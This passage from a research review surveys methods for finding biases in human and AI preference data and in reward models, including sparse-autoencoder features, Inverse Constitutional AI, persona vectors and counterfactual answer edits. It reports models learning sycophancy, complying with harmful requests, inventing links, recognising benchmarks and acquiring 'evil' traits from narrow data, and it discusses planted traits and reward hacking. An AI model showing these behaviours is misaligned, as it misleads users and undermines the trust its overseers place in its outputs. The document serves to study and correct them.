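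On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. Only 4.9 passed when Movva and colleagues replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method of summarising data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same method to the choices of AI judges and found a similar contrast, with 18 features against four.

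A name can pass the test and still fit poorly. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the names as starting points and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. Peng and colleagues point out that once a concept has a name, researchers can also label the data for it directly instead of relying on the feature's values.

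### Measuring a feature's effect on the labels

The final step brings in the labels. For each named feature $j$, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma\big(a + w_j z_j + g\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $w_j$ and $g$ are fitted to the data. The length term keeps a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" from getting a large weight $w_j$ merely because detailed answers are longer. Both $z_j$ and $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ are measured in standard deviations, so raising $z_j$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{w_j}$.

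To get a more intuitive measure, they drop the pairs in which the feature is inactive, replace $z_j$ with 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative, and fit the regression again. The win-rate effect is the average, over the remaining pairs, of

$$\sigma\big(a + w_j + g\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big) - \sigma\big(a + g\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big)$$

If this effect is −14 percentage points and two answers are equally long, the one with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other about 57%.

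Each regression includes only one feature, so when two features often appear together, both can predict preference even if only one affects it. To find out whether they have separate effects, a researcher has to put both into one regression.

### How much of the preference the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how well all the features together predict the labels, using a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. They compared the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B:

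| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They did nearly as well as the reward model on Chatbot Arena, but on HH-RLHF they achieved less than a third of its improvement. Most of the HH-RLHF gap remains when the full embeddings are used instead of the features, so adding more features would not close it. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF evidently learns much that this method cannot describe.

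Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never uses these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one annotator wrote that a list made a bike route easier to follow, which matched a feature for lists. The check shows that the features cover what people notice, but it ignored whether annotators liked or disliked a feature, so it can't confirm that the regressions have the right signs.

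Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project then rated 47 features that predicted the labels in five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, where "helpful" meant that the researcher would explore the feature further. Repeating the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, or from a different random starting point, produced mostly similar features.

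The method also found preferences that researchers already knew about. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 points at equal length. Using prose instead of lists lowered the win rate on Community Alignment by 48 points. Wedgwood and colleagues found a less familiar pattern with AI judges. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty.

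### From a number to a judgement of risk

A large win-rate effect does not show that a preference is harmful. The 48-point penalty for prose may be no more than a taste in layout. To judge the risk, a person has to read the pairs, work out why the labellers chose as they did, and think of prompts where the same habit would do damage. Movva and colleagues write that their method can flag features at risk of reward hacking automatically, but what it produces is a ranked list, and people still have to decide which entries are a problem. They single out three:

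| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 points | 13% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |

The HH-RLHF feature combines two kinds of answer that a developer would want to treat differently. "I'm not sure what you mean" is a poor reply to a clear question, and labellers were right to reject it, but "I don't know when the library opened" may be the best available answer. Because the labels penalise both kinds together, a model could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, which would fit the overconfidence that Zhou and colleagues found.

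Other features in the dataset suggest that labellers mainly disliked empty replies. Avoiding a generic "tell me more" raised the win rate by 4 points, and a feature covering targeted clarifying questions and concrete suggestions raised it by 6. To estimate the risk, a developer could take the pairs in which one answer admits ignorance and check whether the other is correct. The labels reward guessing if the other answer is often invented. If it is usually right, the preference against admitting ignorance is mostly harmless on these prompts, but a model might still carry it over to questions it cannot answer.

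Annotators' dislike of answers about sustainability is unlikely to come from one political camp, although its strength did vary with their politics. About three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each preference varies between annotators. For sustainability, the average weight was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the weights follow a normal distribution, as they assume in their statistical model, about 90% of annotators marked such answers down.

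A better explanation is that the environmental content was irrelevant. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another wanted to build a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The instruction to write answers with "diverse values" probably produced many of these digressions. Annotators also disliked digressions unrelated to the environment. Replacing practical details with cultural or spiritual reflections lowered the win rate by 25 points, while answering directly and practically, without ethical or philosophical reframing, raised it by 36.

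The labels are therefore sensible for these prompts, but they could still mislead a reward model. A model that learned to penalize any mention of sustainability would give low scores to good answers about cutting household emissions. Movva and colleagues did not test whether this happens. A developer could guard against this by adding pairs in which the topic is relevant and the better answer discusses it.

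Refusals on Chatbot Arena raise the opposite concern, because the labellers probably did mean what their votes imply. In the pairs with the highest values, the refusals were mostly appropriate. Users had asked for sexual, violent or otherwise harmful text, and when one model declined and the other complied, they nearly always voted for the one that complied. Their dislike of refusals would be reasonable if the models had been turning down harmless medical questions.

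A related feature, avoiding sexual content, lowered the win rate by 14 points. The drop might have reflected the same dislike of refusals, so Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal feature and, separately, removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. The effect remained both times, so visitors tended to prefer the more sexually explicit answer even when neither model refused.

Labellers for other datasets had the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34. Jokes helped answers on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, so their training data can reward a feature in one part and penalise it in another.

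### Relabelling 1,000 Arena pairs

Each feature has a value for every pair, so a developer can find the pairs behind a worrying preference and change them. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on the original and altered labels and compared them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Leng and colleagues used.

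In most parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On the safety questions, the reward model trained on the original labels succeeded 8.9% of the time, which is so far below chance that it means the model favoured unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

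Changing a small part of the data had a large effect on the intended behaviour, which is strong evidence that the method found the right pairs. But the corrected reward model still chose a wrong answer on more than half of the safety questions. Movva and colleagues also trained only reward models, so the experiment does not show how a chat assistant would behave after training on the new reward, or whether it would start refusing harmless requests.

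The same 1,000 swaps changed the ranking of chat models that Movva and colleagues computed from Arena votes. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick, which had also dropped under style controls, fell five places.

Relabelling makes less sense when people have different tastes. Most annotators for Community Alignment preferred lists to prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred prose. They therefore let the weight on this one feature vary by annotator. With 16 conversations from each annotator, this raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by only 1.1%. Restricting the adjustment to layout avoids training a model to echo each user's political views.

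### Asking a language model for the reasons

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had already tried to describe preference data without a fixed list of features. Their method runs Constitutional AI in reverse, starting from the labels and looking for a short list of written principles that would reproduce them:

$$\max_{C}\; \mathrm{agreement}\big(\ell,\, \ell_M(C)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |C| \leq n$$

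Here $\ell$ stands for the original labels, and $\ell_M(C)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ assigns when it follows $C$, a list of at most $n$ principles.

A language model first reads one labelled pair of answers at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second or neither. Findeis and colleagues discard principles that do not help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and rank the rest by the number of correct votes minus incorrect votes.

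A language model might match the labels just by following its own preferences. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences and searched for principles in half of the data. On the other half, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed labels with these principles and 34% without them, so the principles did contain information about the labels.

To look for biases, they used the method to generate 400 principles from 1,000 pairs and picked out the suspicious ones by hand. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the labels from Chatbot Arena and 58% of those from PRISM. Where numbered lists were relevant, choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 62% of the labels from Chatbot Arena and 72% of those from PRISM.

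Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method for each dataset. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels after they controlled for length and the method's other features, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regression, 34 of their features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena and the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of theirs.

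The comparison also depends on how many principles one examines. Movva and colleagues report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed Arena voters' preference for formatted answers, but Findeis and colleagues had found a preference for numbered lists in Arena data when they searched 400 candidate principles. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles tend to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics. Each method contributed predictive features that the other lacked, so a developer could reasonably use both.

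The two methods also miss different features. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model is told which answer won and suggests reasons, so it may overlook a feature that no sensible person would give as a reason. The sparse autoencoder extracts differences without using the labels, so it can find features that don't look like plausible reasons. But neither method proves why people chose as they did, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may fit the same labels equally well.

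Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also begin with reasons, but they ask a language model to argue for both options and then condense the arguments into a few named dimensions. These dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers, so the reasons a language model lists may leave out much of how such answers differ. In experiments on dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed people what the model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it, which made its later predictions more accurate. Asking labellers of chatbot answers to correct such inferences could settle some doubts that the labels alone cannot.

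### Failures that the search can miss

The features that Movva and colleagues found correlate with the labels but may not have caused them. A reward model can learn these features either way, but the right fix may depend on the cause. If people reject eco-friendly answers because they are off-topic, a developer needs more pairs in which the topic is relevant. Relabelling the existing pairs would reward irrelevant answers.

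The embeddings represent only the answers, not the prompt. Movva and colleagues tried adding the prompt, which raised AUC by less than 0.01 on average. On HH-RLHF, however, terms that combined the prompt with the answers raised it from 0.647 to 0.674. Even where the average gain is small, leaving out the prompt can greatly limit what the method detects. "You're right" reads the same whether the user's claim was true or false, so an embedding of the answer alone may capture flattery or a warm tone, but it can't separate sycophancy from warranted agreement, a distinction Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to make.

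False statements are even harder to find. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about and how it is written, so "The library opened in 1931" and "The library opened in 1934" have nearly the same embedding. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might determine those labels and the embeddings were unlikely to capture it. Wedgwood and colleagues did the same. So this kind of search can show that labellers like a confident tone or a list of sources, but not that they chose answers with invented facts.

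The search can also miss rare features. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues created a preference for lists by adding pairs that made up only 0.14% of the training data, or about one pair in 700. With 32 features and about four active per pair, each feature is active in about one pair in eight on average, so such a rare difference is unlikely to get its own feature. Reading the flagged pairs would not have revealed the cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy either, because Blank and colleagues found that its signal was spread across pairs that each looked neutral.

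Methods that predict the labels better have so far produced features that are much harder to interpret. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a neural network on the embeddings of the prompt and both answers, then extracted 32 features from the network. These predicted the AI judges' choices with an AUC of 0.81–0.84, compared with 0.61–0.66 for the features from the ordinary sparse autoencoder. But at most six of the 32 had a description that passed the test, so most of the improvement in prediction remained unexplained.

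## Predicting and choosing what a model will learn from its data

A feature can predict the labels in a dataset without having much effect on a model trained on that dataset. Another feature may be easier to learn, or the model may already show the feature so often that training can barely increase it. Training can also move a model in the opposite direction from the labels. For example, DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic although the labels slightly favoured correcting the user. To predict what training will change, some researchers examine the internal activations that the data produces in the model they are about to train. These activations reflect the differences between answers that the model can already represent.

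### Hypotheses from the model's own features

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Dolci, the OLMo 3 training data that Blank and colleagues also studied. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's sample answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. They then recorded which features were active in each of Dolci's 260,000 preference pairs. Their autoencoder has about 65,000 features, compared with 32 in the one Movva and colleagues trained on text embeddings. Many of the 65,000 are very narrow, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

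They next looked for clusters that are more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. For pair $i$ and cluster $R_m$, the difference is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > 0.01]\Big)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster has ten features related to refusing a request. If six pass the threshold only in the rejected answer and one only in the chosen answer, then $u = (1-6)/10 = -0.5$.

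To form hypotheses, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring which answer was chosen. For each group and each cluster, they subtracted the average of $u$ outside the group from the average inside it. If the refusal cluster averages −0.30 among requests for harmful text and −0.05 elsewhere, the result is −0.25, and the hypothesis is that DPO will make refusals of such requests rarer. The subtraction removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as longer chosen answers activating more features. They split the data in half and kept only hypotheses that predicted the same direction of change in both halves.

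A variant of the method groups the pairs by the features active in the prompt. This can show whether the labels favour refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones. Movva and colleagues' method can easily miss this distinction because its embeddings leave out the prompt.

An interactive viewer shows the strongest hypotheses, with short descriptions of the clusters written by GPT-5-mini. A reviewer reads sample prompts and answers, checks whether the description fits, and decides whether training should suppress the feature, strengthen it or leave it alone. One entry concerns requests for fiction on taboo subjects. The descriptions do not affect the ranking, but a poor one could mislead the reviewer.

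### Predicted and actual changes

Bhalla and colleagues tested the hypotheses by running DPO on the data. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, and compared the change in each cluster with the predicted change. The predictions based on the content of the answers accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.90$), and the prompt-specific predictions accounted for 58%. The prompt-specific predictions were probably less accurate because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

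These are strong results, but the test prompts came from the training data, where DPO is most likely to reproduce the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Also, $R^2$ measures overall fit, not the share of individual flags that proved correct.

For a few flags, the researchers measured the behaviour directly. The viewer had shown that many chosen answers complied with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard safety tests. Four prompt-specific behaviours also became more common:

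- praising users who proposed speculative physics theories, and accepting their framing
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- adding links to answers on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented

All five of these flags proved correct. But the researchers had picked them because they were among the most striking entries, so the result does not show how often a typical flag would be right.

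### Ways to suppress or strengthen a feature

Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. To stop a model from learning one concept, they try to account for its contribution another way, so that training doesn't need to build it into the model. They compare four methods for this.

Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues' penalty does for agreement. The score could be the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The score's weight, $\lambda$, sets the strength of the correction, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards the concept instead. In DPO, the correction enters the loss much as Park and colleagues' length penalty does.

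Data filtering removes the pairs that express the concept, or only the tokens that do. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training. The model can then produce the chosen answers without changing its weights to express the concept. The developer stops adding the direction once training ends. Inoculation prompting serves the same purpose by adding an instruction to training prompts that users' prompts do not contain. For example, a training prompt might ask for "frequent exclamation marks", so that the model links them to the instruction and not to good answers in general.

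Bhalla and colleagues first tried these methods on traits they had planted, including formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence and mentioning goblins. For each trait, they altered about 5% of both the fine-tuning answers and the preference pairs. They changed the fine-tuning data as well because a trait that the starting model almost never shows is hard to strengthen with DPO, as the formula for amplification implies. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a set of standard tests. The interventions greatly reduced the planted traits, although filtering tokens worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness, which are spread across a whole answer.

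### Style and safeguards

The next experiments used the unaltered Dolci data. To reduce excessive formatting, Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, one at a time. They counted each element in the model's answers with a simple text search. Ordinary DPO had made these elements more frequent. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward came closest to restoring the rates from before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks.

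But suppressing one element usually suppressed the others too. A classifier trained to detect bold text, for example, partly detected a general style that also included tables and emoji. Using scores from sparse-autoencoder features was more selective but reduced the targeted element less, perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold text into several features for different contexts. A developer who wants fewer emoji but the same number of tables would therefore need to check both after training.

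To study safeguards, the researchers compared four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests but also less likely to refuse harmless ones, so part of the change was desirable. Of the methods they tried, only reward shaping raised refusals of harmful requests and kept refusals of harmless ones low with any consistency across the four models. A larger $\lambda$ produced more refusals, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to give up for safety. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it from these experiments.

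Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusals by using activation steering on the chosen answers, but the trained models responded less to the refusal direction than before. Training had apparently counteracted the steering. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, because it accounted for the preference against refusing, which they wanted the model to ignore.

### Sycophancy and personality

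The researchers could not always prevent a behaviour they had correctly predicted. The best intervention for each of the four prompt-specific behaviours reduced the average score, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. DPO still made the model more willing to write questionable fan fiction after the researchers removed pairs that matched patterns for it. The fine-tuning data contained a much larger set of such stories, so the model had already learned to write them.

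The model scored high on general tests of sycophancy before DPO, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Reward shaping returned the score to about its earlier level. Larger values of $\lambda$ did not lower it further and eventually reduced accuracy on other tasks. The penalty changes training only on pairs whose answers differ in sycophancy, and Bhalla and colleagues found few clear examples outside the physics cluster. These results fit the evidence from Yang and colleagues that much of a model's sycophancy is already present after fine-tuning.

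Playfulness was easier to change than sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues rewarded it throughout DPO and had a language model rate how playful the answers were from 0 to 4, where 0 was the ordinary DPO model's level. The rating rose steadily with the strength of the reward, while performance on other tasks fell roughly in proportion. They also made a model more poetic in creative writing. Tone varies across many kinds of answer, which gives such a reward far more to act on than sycophancy did.

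### Persona vectors

Bhalla and colleagues obtained their personality directions with the recipe for persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, a researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers to the same prompts that do not. For hallucination, one answer might invent an opening date for the library while the other admits not knowing it. The researcher runs both sets through the model and subtracts the average activations:

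$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ contains the activations from answers with the trait and $H^-$ those from answers without it. The researcher then scales $v$ to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction this way, and it separated new sycophantic answers from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.99. GPT-4.1-mini wrote those answers to display the trait openly, so they were easier to tell apart than most answers in real data.

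A developer can use the direction to score training data before any training. The projection difference compares the answer in the dataset, $y$, with the answer that the model would give by itself, $y'$:

$$I(x,y) = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ stands for the model's average activations on an answer. Suppose one answer in the data scores 3.0 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 2.8, while another scores 1.5 and the model's own scores 0.2. The first answer is more sycophantic, but the second should change the model more, because it is further from what the model already does.

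Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Concept Influence* by retraining models. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistakes in school mathematics or objectionable opinions. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by how much each should contribute to one of two traits, sycophancy or "evil", and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on different parts of the ranking.

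In every setting, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, at least with the better ranking methods. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on all the data. With insecure code, models trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and those trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

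Persona vectors were least reliable when the training data did not resemble the behaviour in question. They worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples resembled the test answers. But a simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematical mistakes. The projection difference did better, but was still less reliable on the mathematical data than influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if an example counted for slightly more.

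Kowal and colleagues combined the two ideas by estimating each example's influence on the persona vector itself. Their method gave the best results on the four datasets, but it took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 57 for the simpler score. These times exclude a large preliminary calculation that the slower methods need.

The simplest score did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following test score from 38 to 67, but also raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data with the lowest "evil" scores produced the same test score of 67, and the model's "evil" score was only 0.8. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how well the scores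 would work on preference pairs.

Persona vectors also appear to be stable enough for this use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early stages of OLMo 3's pretraining could still strengthen the same traits in the finished model. So a direction taken before DPO can still be meaningful afterwards, but this does not show that it predicts what DPO will change.

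*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reported a less encouraging result when it used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of training text that gave a model the same false facts. The vectors separated new examples of their traits perfectly, but only sycophancy differed between the two kinds of text for every fact, and the researchers could not interpret that difference as a clear sign of misalignment. They add that this kind of screening can flag only traits chosen in advance. Even a suitable direction may not identify pairs worth removing, as the failed attempts to filter OLMo 3's data showed.

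### Checking a flag by removing the feature

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for surface patterns in labelled text and then checks whether a trained model uses them. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for whether an answer has more than 300 words. Qwen3-32B checks the code. A program then runs it on all the examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in another part held back for confirmation.

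Ravuru and Srivastava test a trained classifier by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should give the label associated with it a lower probability after the rewrite. They count a flag as confirmed if the average drop is statistically significant and exceeds three percentage points. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept the correct label.

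They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also tested classifiers of toxic comments and film reviews:

| Task | Model | Flags tested | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
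| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

On MNLI, BERT and RoBERTa both tended to predict that one sentence followed from another if the two shared many words. BERT also relied on three patterns that had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data. The pattern most strongly associated with a label had no clear effect on either model. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but it was rare, and with only 27 usable rewrites the test could easily have missed a real effect.

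The film reviews show that a feature can correlate strongly with a label without the model relying on it much. Words such as "stupid" and "worst" predicted a negative label well, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions as long as the review stayed negative, which makes sense because the rest of the review still supported the label. For toxic comments, the rewrites removed all the flagged patterns in a comment at once, which may overstate each pattern's importance. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, they confirmed nine of the ten for BERT.

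Correcting for confirmed patterns also raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on HANS, a test designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails. Correcting for the unconfirmed patterns in film reviews barely changed accuracy on IMDB.

### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, the test of reward models that Movva and colleagues used. In the table, an odds ratio of 6.4 means that the pattern multiplies the odds of the outcome by 6.4:

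| Part of the test | Pattern | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Refusal of a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
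| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

None of 95 candidate patterns predicted the outcome in the part of the test on following precise instructions. Either that part has no such shortcuts or the search could not express them.

Ravuru and Srivastava write that the search recovered known biases of reward models without being told to look for them. It had no labels when it proposed patterns, but its instructions gave text length as an example of what to look for. The length result is also the opposite of the known bias. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models favour long answers, but in RewardBench 2 long answers are rejected more often. A reward model that favoured long answers would do worse on these questions, and one that favoured short answers could score well without judging their content.

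Some of the other patterns are not shortcuts. If a prompt asks for someone's private details, a refusal may be the right answer. Rejection is also easy to predict because 75% of the answers in most of the test are wrong. About 82% of the Focus answers with more than 300 words were rejected, only slightly above that 75%.

The search found these patterns in the benchmark's labels, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model for them. All their confirmed flags come from text classifiers. The method is also limited to patterns that a line of code can detect, such as length, headings and apologies. It cannot detect whether an answer is false or agrees with a user who is wrong.

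## Testing a trained reward model with edited answers

A trained reward model can score any answer, including kinds that labellers never saw, so a developer can run a controlled test before training any policy on the reward. The developer rewrites an answer to be longer, more flattering or more confident, keeps everything else the same, and compares the scores of the two versions. This separates the effect of that feature from the effects of other properties that usually accompany it in preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used this method to test bold text and lists, and Leng and colleagues used it to test stated confidence.

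For a feature $A$, the average effect on the score is

$$\tau_A = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions with and without the feature. If $\tau_A$ is positive, the reward model favours the feature on the prompts tested. That may be correct, so the test also needs something to compare the scores with, such as people's choices between the same two versions or a known right answer.

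### Edits that change more than one feature

It is hard to change only one feature of a text. For example, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) lengthened an answer about exercise. The short version lists three benefits. The long one also specifies at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol and says only that people "may" experience the benefits. A reward model could score it higher for the extra facts or lower for the hedge, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of length alone.

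Rewriting an answer also has side effects, such as smoother grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice and compares the two rewrites. Suppose the original scores 2.0, a longer rewrite scores 2.6, and a shortened version of that rewrite scores 2.4. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original would put the effect of length at 0.6. Comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.2, because both have the side effects of rewriting. RATE cannot correct for side effects that the second rewrite undoes, such as an added remark about cortisol that it deletes.

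In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ask models from three companies to rewrite answers with minimal edits. An effect that appears with all three is unlikely to come from the way one model edits, although all three might add facts when told to lengthen an answer.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each feature in both directions, by adding it to a low-scoring answer and removing it from a high-scoring one. One example shows why this helps. A user asks why cattle can fly, and a confused answer mentions wings but also says that cattle are not capable of flight. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit had also cleared up the confusion. When the rewriting model removed the direct opening from an answer that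 was already correct and clear, the score fell by only 1.3, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of directness.

### Five features compared with people's choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 edited pairs for each. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs, and three people chose between the two versions in each pair.

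The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while the majority of people preferred it in 34%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for the majority of people, and the vaguer version in about 61%. For both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, so by this standard the preference for structure was not an error.

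In the sycophancy test, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three language models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75–85% of the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the edits made the answers more validating. The test therefore measures flattery more than agreement with factual errors.

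Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, but part of that disagreement is noise in the human votes. Based on the reported agreement rates, only about 16% of the majority verdicts on length were unanimous, compared with 57% for vagueness. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. Their example of a vague answer also has a series of labelled points, while the specific one is in prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

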